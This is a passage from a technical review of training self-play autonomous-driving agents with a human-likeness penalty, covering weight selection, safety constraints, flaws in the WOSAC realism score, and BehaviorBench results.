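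| Chang and colleagues | Tokenised model | Reverse | Up to 1 | 0.75 |

The first three weights are close, but this is weak evidence for a universal value because Daphne Cornelisse co-wrote all three papers, and the methods use similar clones and the same KL direction. The highest weights that worked also differ by a factor of 100 between Chang and colleagues' two kinds of human model.

One reason for the spread is how sharply the human model concentrates its probability. Cornelisse and Vinitsky's clone had an average entropy of about 0.1 on its training vehicles, where the maximum for 651 actions is 6.48, so it usually put nearly all its probability on one action. Under reverse KL, the penalty for choosing any other action can then be very large, so the penalty needs a smaller weight.

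The effect of a given weight also depends on the number of action components. A clone with separate outputs for forward movement, sideways movement and turning contributes three divergences per decision, while a tokenised model contributes one. A threefold change in the weight may only compensate for this difference.

The rest of the training objective also differs between studies, including whether PPO rescales the advantages. Cornelisse and Vinitsky's loss multiplies the PPO term by 1 − λ, where λ is the weight, so their 0.06 corresponds to 0.064 in the other studies. A penalty in the reward adds up over a whole episode, while a penalty in the loss is averaged over decisions, so the same weight can have very different effects.

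### Choosing a weight

An engineer can use the following procedure to narrow the search before training many agents. It combines practices from these studies with the arithmetic above, but no study has tested it as a whole.

1. **Fix the safety penalties.** If they change during the search, it is impossible to tell which change affected the driving. They should also reflect how serious a collision is. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) adds 0.1 to the collision penalty for every metre per second of speed. With a base penalty of 0.75, a collision at 15 m/s would then cost 2.25, and the threshold in the emergency-stop example would rise from 0.006 to 0.018.

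2. **Measure the human-likeness cost of typical episodes.** The engineer uses the human model to score ordinary human drives, drives by an agent trained without it, and a set of emergency stops, all before applying the weight. Let D be the extra cost of the plain agent's hasty driving and E the extra cost of an emergency stop. If hurrying gains 0.16 and a collision costs 0.75, a useful weight lies between 0.16/D and 0.75/E. In the Gaussian example with σ = 1, D is 90 and E is 125. For a tokenised model that gives hard braking a probability of 0.001, one second of braking costs 5 × 6.9 = 34.5, so the weight should be below about 0.02.

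3. **Sweep the weight.** Values that increase by a factor of two or three cover the range quickly, and several random seeds per value show which differences are real. If the range from step 2 is empty, no single weight will work, and the engineer should improve the human model or change the form of the reward. For a KL penalty in the loss, step 2 gives only a rough guide because the penalty never enters the return, so the sweep has to be wider.

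4. **Plot the frontier.** Each saved version of each agent gives one point for success and realism. At-fault collisions and off-road events need their own plots, because a success rate can hide them. The engineer should then retest the chosen version on new scenes, since the best of many noisy results tends to look better than it is. A separate set of emergencies is useful too, as these are too rare to affect the averages.

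A single agent could cover the whole range of weights. Cornelisse and colleagues' network takes the weight as an input, although they kept it at 0.075 throughout. If training used a different weight for each episode, engineers could choose the degree of human-likeness afterwards, much as GIGAFLOW's users choose a driving style.

### Schedules, clipping and the goal reward

A fixed weight on human-likeness has to suit both an agent that can't yet drive and one that drives well. *Annealing* lowers the weight during training, so the agent first learns from the human model and then explores more freely.

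The evidence for this comes from outside driving. *Oracle-Guided Masked Contrastive Reinforcement Learning for Visuomotor Policies* (2025) trained agents that act from camera images and also imitate an expert policy, with the weight on imitation falling over time. A linear decrease worked better than a fixed weight, which limited exploration late in training. It also worked better than an exponential decrease of 5% every 1,000 steps, which halved the weight about every 13,500 steps and removed the guidance too early.

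Human-likeness is one of the things engineers want from a finished driving agent, so the weight on the human-likeness penalty shouldn't fall to zero. In both of Cornelisse's studies, when agents trained without a penalty, their KL divergence from the human model rose throughout training, even after they had learned to reach their goals. It seems safer to lower the weight to a small positive value and keep it there.

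Some agents may already have been trained with a falling weight unintentionally. When PPO divides advantages by their standard deviation, the effective weight shrinks as that standard deviation falls. If the standard deviation drops from 0.5 to 0.05 as the agent improves, a stated weight of 0.08 is effectively 0.04 at first and 0.004 later. This could contribute to the slow loss of realism in NOMAD, though the paper doesn't test it.

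Clipping the penalty addresses emergencies more directly. In the example with σ = 1, each step of hard braking adds a penalty of 12.5 before weighting. Limiting this to 5 per step reduces the weighted total from 1.25 to 0.50, so the agent brakes. However, braking at −5 m/s² and at −8 m/s² then receives the same penalty per step, so the human-likeness term gives the agent no reason to choose the gentler braking.

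The engineer can also reduce the agent's incentive to hurry, so that the human model has less to correct. Dropping the goal reward, as Chang and colleagues did, is an option only for simulated traffic. A milder change is to raise the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999. The agent then gains only 0.025, rather than 0.16, by arriving after 38 steps instead of 64, so a much smaller human-likeness weight is enough to offset the gain.

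### Safety as a constraint

All these methods still put a price on collisions, and a large enough human-likeness cost can exceed it. Constrained reinforcement learning instead sets a limit. The agent maximises its return J_r from goals and human-likeness while keeping its average safety cost J_c, such as its collision rate, below a budget d. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025) gives the usual form, which is equivalent to maximising

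J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

where the multiplier λ ≥ 0 acts as an adjustable collision penalty. In *SafeDojo* (2026), λ rises when the average safety cost exceeds the budget, which avoids having to choose a fixed penalty by hand.

In the emergency-stop example with σ = 1, λ might start at 0.75. The agent crashes and the collision rate exceeds the budget, so λ rises. Once λ passes 1.25, the agent starts to brake. The collision rate then drops below the budget, so λ falls and the crashes may return. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) identifies this kind of oscillation and sensitivity to the starting value of λ as known weaknesses of the method.

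The constraint also applies only to the average. If the emergency occurs in one drive in 1,000 and the constraint allows five collisions per 1,000 drives, the agent can crash in every emergency and still satisfy it. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) describes a version with a separate multiplier for each state, which can penalize collisions heavily in the emergency without changing ordinary driving.

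The same paper describes a *safety layer*, which replaces an unsafe action with the nearest one that a learned model predicts to be safe. If the policy proposes −1 m/s² but the model predicts that only braking at −6 m/s² or harder is safe, the car brakes at −6 m/s², whatever the human-likeness weight is. The layer only helps if the model predicts the hazard, and the car has to solve a small optimisation problem at every step.

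Training can build similar corrections into the policy. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) alternates ordinary imitation updates with updates that move the network's actions towards the nearest safe ones. In simulated racing, this cut the share of episodes with a violation from 15% to 1% without increasing lap times. With the best penalty weight, the share was about six times as high as with this method. The finished network drives without a safety layer. However, the paper's mathematical guarantees don't hold in the racing task, where the benefit came through the data the method collected during training.

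Constraints can also conflict with each other. *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* (2026) considers a car with a limit on acceleration and a rule to keep a safe distance from pedestrians. When the car detects a pedestrian late, it can't satisfy both. The expert that supplied the training data hit pedestrians in 18% of cases. A policy with only the acceleration limit hit them in 31%, and one that ranked both constraints equally hit them in 14%. A policy that gave the pedestrian rule priority had no collisions. Like the acceleration limit, a human-likeness term discourages hard braking, so ranking safety above it would remove the need to find a human-likeness weight low enough for every emergency.

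## How human-likeness is measured and what the measures miss

To choose a human-likeness weight, an engineer needs to measure human-likeness. Most of the self-play studies use the WOSAC realism score, which measures how well a set of simulated drives predicts one recorded drive. A high score means that an agent resembles recorded traffic, but the score doesn't measure how well people would cope with the agent on the road.

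### How the realism score works

A test scene begins with about one second of recorded traffic, and the simulated agents then drive for eight seconds.

1. The simulator runs the scene 32 times from the same starting point.
2. For each road user, a program calculates nine features. Four are kinematic: speed, acceleration and the equivalents for turning. Three describe interactions: distance to the nearest road user, time to collision, and whether a collision occurred. Two describe the map: distance to the road edge, and whether the vehicle left the road.
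3. The program makes a histogram of the simulated values of each feature. As the formula in *SceneDiffuser* (2024) shows, it pools all runs and time steps, so a speed histogram holds 32 × 80 = 2,560 values. Collisions and road departures count at most once per run.
4. The program looks up the probability of the recorded value at each time step and takes the geometric mean over the drive.
5. It averages the results over road users and scenes, then combines the features in a weighted sum.

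Scores from different versions of Waymo's sim agents challenge aren't comparable because the features and their weights have changed. The original weights, given in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, count collisions and road departures double, so each makes up about 18% of the total. Cornelisse's *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy* examines a later version that gives each of them 25% and the four kinematic features 20% together. For 2025, Waymo's challenge page, *Sim Agents*, lists a tenth feature, whether a vehicle ran a red light.

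A perfect copy of a recorded drive gets a speed score below 1 when the speed varies. Suppose a recorded car spends half the drive at 5 m/s and half at 10 m/s. If it spends 30% of the time at 5 m/s, 50% at 10 m/s and 20% at 15 m/s across 32 simulations, its speed score is √(0.3 × 0.5) = 0.39. If all 32 simulations copied the recording exactly, the score would be √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5.

*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* reports scores of 0.80 for the recorded driving itself and 0.41 for random motion, a usable range of about 0.4. If the same limits apply to Cornelisse and colleagues' scenes, the rise from 0.680 to 0.725 with 30 minutes of human data covers about 12% of that range.

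Pooling the time steps allows an agent to do the right thing slightly earlier or later than the recorded driver. But as Cornelisse points out, it also makes the score insensitive to timing. If a recorded car waits at a junction for four seconds and then drives for four, a simulated car that drives first and then waits can get the same speed score. The interaction features would differ only if the new order changed the car's distances to other road users.

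The score rewards variety. In Waymo's tests, a motion-prediction model scored 11% higher when it generated 32 different futures than when it repeated its most likely one 32 times. This helps explain why a likelihood reward does little to improve realism.

### Distance from the recorded path

Average displacement error is the mean distance between the simulated car and the recorded car at the same moment. It is sensitive to timing, but it counts any departure from the one recording as error. A simulated car in the next lane, 3.5 metres away, has an error of about 3.5 metres even if half of drivers would choose that lane. A car that follows the recorded path one second late at 15 m/s has an error of 15 metres. Many studies therefore report the error of only the closest of 32 simulated drives, but then the other 31 don't affect the result, however unrealistic they are.

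*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* calculated both measures for several kinds of driver in 1,000 busy Waymo scenes. The aggressive, normal and cautious drivers are one network run with different reward coefficients, as in GIGAFLOW.

| Driver | Realism | Average displacement error |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded driving | 0.80 | 0 m |
| SMART | 0.74 | 3.7 m |
| Normal | 0.69 | 6.0 m |
| Aggressive | 0.68 | 5.4 m |
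| Cautious | 0.68 | 14.1 m |
| Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) | 0.67 | 7.4 m |
| Plain self-play | 0.64 | 6.5 m |
| Random motion | 0.41 | 34.0 m |

The cautious and aggressive drivers have the same realism score, although the cautious one is on average nearly three times as far from the recorded car. Plain self-play has a smaller displacement error than the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) but a lower realism score. Cornelisse and colleagues separate errors along the path from errors across it, which is more informative than the realism score or the displacement error alone.

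### When the recording is a poor guide

Chang and colleagues found that the realism score also penalises some valid alternatives to what the recorded driver did. In one scene, the recorded car turned into a parking lot, while their agent continued straight. The agent never left the road, but its map score was low because it hadn't made the same turn.

In other scenes the recording was wrong. Sensor noise made two vehicles appear to overlap, so agents that avoided the collision received a low collision score. Another recorded car appeared to hit the road edge, and agents that stayed on the road scored close to zero for that feature. The program adds 0.1 to each histogram bin to avoid zero probabilities, so an agent that stays on the road in all 32 runs scores 0.1/32.2 = 0.003, while one that leaves the road in every run scores 0.997.

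Cornelisse checked 5,000 random Waymo scenes and found a collision in 4.2% of recorded trajectories and a road departure in 16.3%. The dataset shows ordinary driving, so nearly all the collisions must be labelling errors.

Cornelisse then scored a hypothetical driver that copies every recorded path but never collides or leaves the road. It scored 0.72, whereas exact copies of the recordings scored 0.82 on a separate set of scenes without collisions or road departures. Since each of these two kinds of event carries a quarter of the weight, the error rates explain only about 0.05 of the 0.10 difference. Those rates cover only the less noisy vehicles, so errors among the others may explain some of the rest.

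The score also doesn't measure how often a car collides within a run. When Cornelisse added one collision to each of 32 perfect copies, the score fell from 0.82 to 0.57. Adding collisions at every step of a single copy barely changed the score.

False collisions don't reward reckless driving in general. If 4.2% of recordings contain one and an agent collides at random with probability c, its expected collision score is

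0.958(1 − c) + 0.042c = 0.958 − 0.916c

which is highest when it never collides. An agent benefits from the errors only if it can tell which recordings contain them, perhaps because two vehicles already overlap at the start.

### Realism and safety rank methods differently

The fine-tuned SMART model scores 0.755 for realism and spiced self-play scores 0.725, yet SMART collides about thirty times as often when it drives every vehicle. Collisions carry a quarter of the weight in the realism score, so where the recorded car doesn't collide, a collision rate of 6.1% lowers the score by only 0.25 × 0.061 = 0.015. A model can offset that loss if its speeds and distances are slightly closer to those of human drivers.

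The comparison also favours spiced self-play in one respect, because Cornelisse and colleagues give each agent the recorded car's final position as its goal. This reveals part of the future that the agent is scored on matching. SMART does not receive this information and still scores higher.

Waymo's researchers defend counting collisions as part of realism because real traffic includes distracted drivers, and a simulator without them would make a test too easy. They acknowledge that their dataset contains few examples of such driving. Cornelisse proposes treating collisions and road departures as constraints and measuring human-likeness separately, which is more suitable for a self-driving car.

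### The same dataset as teacher and judge

Chang and colleagues trained their human model on Waymo recordings and measured realism on about 880 other Waymo scenes, which rules out simple memorisation. But both sets come from the same cities and sensors, and have the same kinds of labelling error. A human model can learn where false collisions tend to occur and pass that pattern on to the agent, which then scores higher for reproducing a fault in the data.

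The KL penalty comes close to optimising the realism score directly, since it pulls the agent towards a model that assigns high probability to Waymo recordings. If training works, some gain in the score is almost guaranteed. The less severe impacts and the longer, more human episode times in Cornelisse and colleagues' experiments depend less on this overlap between the penalty and the score.

Cornelisse and colleagues also raise the possibility that spiced self-play needs so little human driving data because Waymo's recordings are all alike. To check, they trained SMART on the same small subsets. With 30 minutes of data, SMART's at-fault collision rate among replayed drivers was 12.5%, compared with 0.7% for spiced self-play. Uniform data therefore can't be the whole explanation, though the method may need more data in places where people drive differently.

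NOMAD provides the best evidence against pure circularity. Its human model came from Boston, but it still improved realism when the agents were scored against drivers in Singapore.

### Stand-ins for human partners

Realism scores describe how an agent moves, but testing how it coordinates requires other drivers. The usual substitutes for these drivers are replayed recordings, rule-based cars and copies of the agent.

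Replayed cars are more aggressive than the recorded drivers were, because they never yield to the agent. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* points out that cars controlled by rule-based models such as IDM are too accommodating. These cars also react in one fixed way, which an agent can learn to rely on. Copies of the agent react in more complex ways, but they share its driving conventions.

At-fault collision rates correct for some of the unfairness of replay, but they depend on how fault is defined. Cornelisse and colleagues blame the agent only if the other vehicle is in front and the agent is moving towards it. An agent that cuts in and gets hit from behind isn't at fault under this rule, although a human driver might well be. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* also counts collisions from the side or behind if the agent was changing lanes.

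### A benchmark with varied traffic

*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* introduces BehaviorBench, a benchmark that tests each planner in eight kinds of traffic: IDM, plain self-play agents, SMART, replayed recordings, the aggressive, normal and cautious drivers, and a mixture of those three styles.

The benchmark uses 1,000 random scenes and 1,000 busy ones from Waymo's validation data. A scene counts as busy if, for example, the test car's recorded path crosses many others, or the car spends a long time within three seconds of a collision. A planner scores zero for a scene if it causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal. Otherwise it scores up to 100 for keeping to its lane and driving comfortably.

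The table gives results for the busy scenes. PDM is a rule-based planner that compares 15 speed plans, and the hybrid switches from PDM to a self-play policy when none of those plans works.

| Planner | Self-play traffic | IDM | SMART traffic | Replay | Cautious traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | 59.5 | 45.1 | 47.2 | 37.1 | 40.1 |
| SMART | 33.8 | 28.1 | 36.8 | 38.3 | 10.0 |
| PDM | 29.2 | 24.1 | 30.4 | 20.7 | 8.4 |
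| Hybrid | 74.0 | 57.1 | 62.9 | 52.4 | 39.1 |

The paper concludes that self-play agents overfit to the traffic they trained with. The self-play planner's score falls by 24% between the two kinds of traffic, from 59.5 to 45.1, but this is weak evidence of overfitting because self-play traffic seems to be easier for other planners too. PDM's score falls by 18% and IDM's by 27%, although neither trained with any traffic. Self-play traffic may be easier because its cars hurry to their goals and then disappear from the scene, which leaves more room for other cars.

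The planners' relative scores depend on the traffic they are tested in. Plain self-play beats SMART by 26 points in self-play traffic, but the two are roughly level among replayed drivers, where SMART, which learned from recordings, gets its best score. Familiarity with the traffic can't explain every difference, though, because self-play leads by 30 points in cautious traffic, and neither planner trained with those drivers.

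Collision rates support the paper's conclusion more directly. During 100 billion training steps, five times as many as spiced self-play used, plain self-play agents hardly ever caused collisions with other plain self-play agents. Their collision rate in IDM traffic stayed about ten times as high and didn't improve steadily. A more detailed reward widened the gap further. More self-play alone therefore doesn't seem to solve the problem.

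BehaviorBench includes no self-play agent trained with a human model, so it doesn't show whether human data would narrow the gap. Cornelisse and colleagues' IDM test suggests a modest benefit at most. The benchmark also lacks traffic lights and stop signs, and its pedestrians and cyclists only replay recorded paths.

### Does lower agreement with replay mean greater realism?

Chang and colleagues also tested their SPACeR agents as traffic for evaluating other planners. They collected about 40 planners: 10 based on IDM, 10 that choose among sampled trajectories, and a group of self-play policies (18 according to the main text, 22 according to the appendix). They scored every planner among replayed cars, cars driven by the CAT-K human model, and SPACeR agents, each in separate tests. They then correlated the planners' scores in each kind of simulated traffic with their scores in replay.

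SPACeR traffic had the lower correlation with replay, especially for collisions. Chang and colleagues interpret this as evidence that their agents react more realistically. They may be right, since a planner that brakes early may be hit from behind in replay, and traffic that can brake would correct its score.

But many kinds of unrealistic traffic would also lower the correlation. Cars that swerved out of everyone's way, for example, would raise the scores of dangerous planners. Traffic that moved completely at random might appear the most realistic by this standard, because random variation as large as the real differences between planners would reduce a correlation of 1 to 0.71.

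The choice of planners could matter too. Some self-play policies earned a *reward* for colliding or leaving the road, and a few extreme planners can strongly affect a correlation. The self-play planners also share a simulator and network design with the SPACeR agents, which may make them unusually compatible.

Replay isn't a correct answer to compare with, so neither a high nor a low correlation with it establishes realism. A better test would check which simulated traffic gives planners the same ranking they get when driving among people. In Chang and colleagues' videos, SPACeR agents avoid collisions that replayed cars could not. This is more direct evidence that the agents react, but it doesn't show that they react as people would.

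### Evidence from people

The main results for self-play agents trained with a frozen human model come from simulations that replace people with recordings, formulas or other trained agents. Cornelisse and colleagues describe transfer to the road as an open question. Their results don't show whether a person would find the agents predictable, or would have to brake or give way more often around them.

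Researchers could test human-likeness by asking people to tell apart unlabelled clips of human and simulated driving, which would reveal odd timing that the realism score doesn't measure. They could also have people drive among the agents in a simulator and measure what Cornelisse suggests benchmarks should cover, such as yielding and the gaps that drivers accept.

A simulator study needn't be very large. Suppose agents driving among people had at-fault collisions at the same rates as in replay, 2.1% without human data and 0.7% with it. Detecting that difference with 80% probability at the 5% significance level would take about 1,100 independent nine-second encounters per agent, or just under three hours of driving. Unlike replayed cars, people can brake, so collisions would probably be rarer and the study would have to be longer or count more frequent events, such as hard braking.

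A road test would add perception errors, which these simulations mostly leave out. For example, Cornelisse and colleagues' agents receive the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles directly from the simulator.
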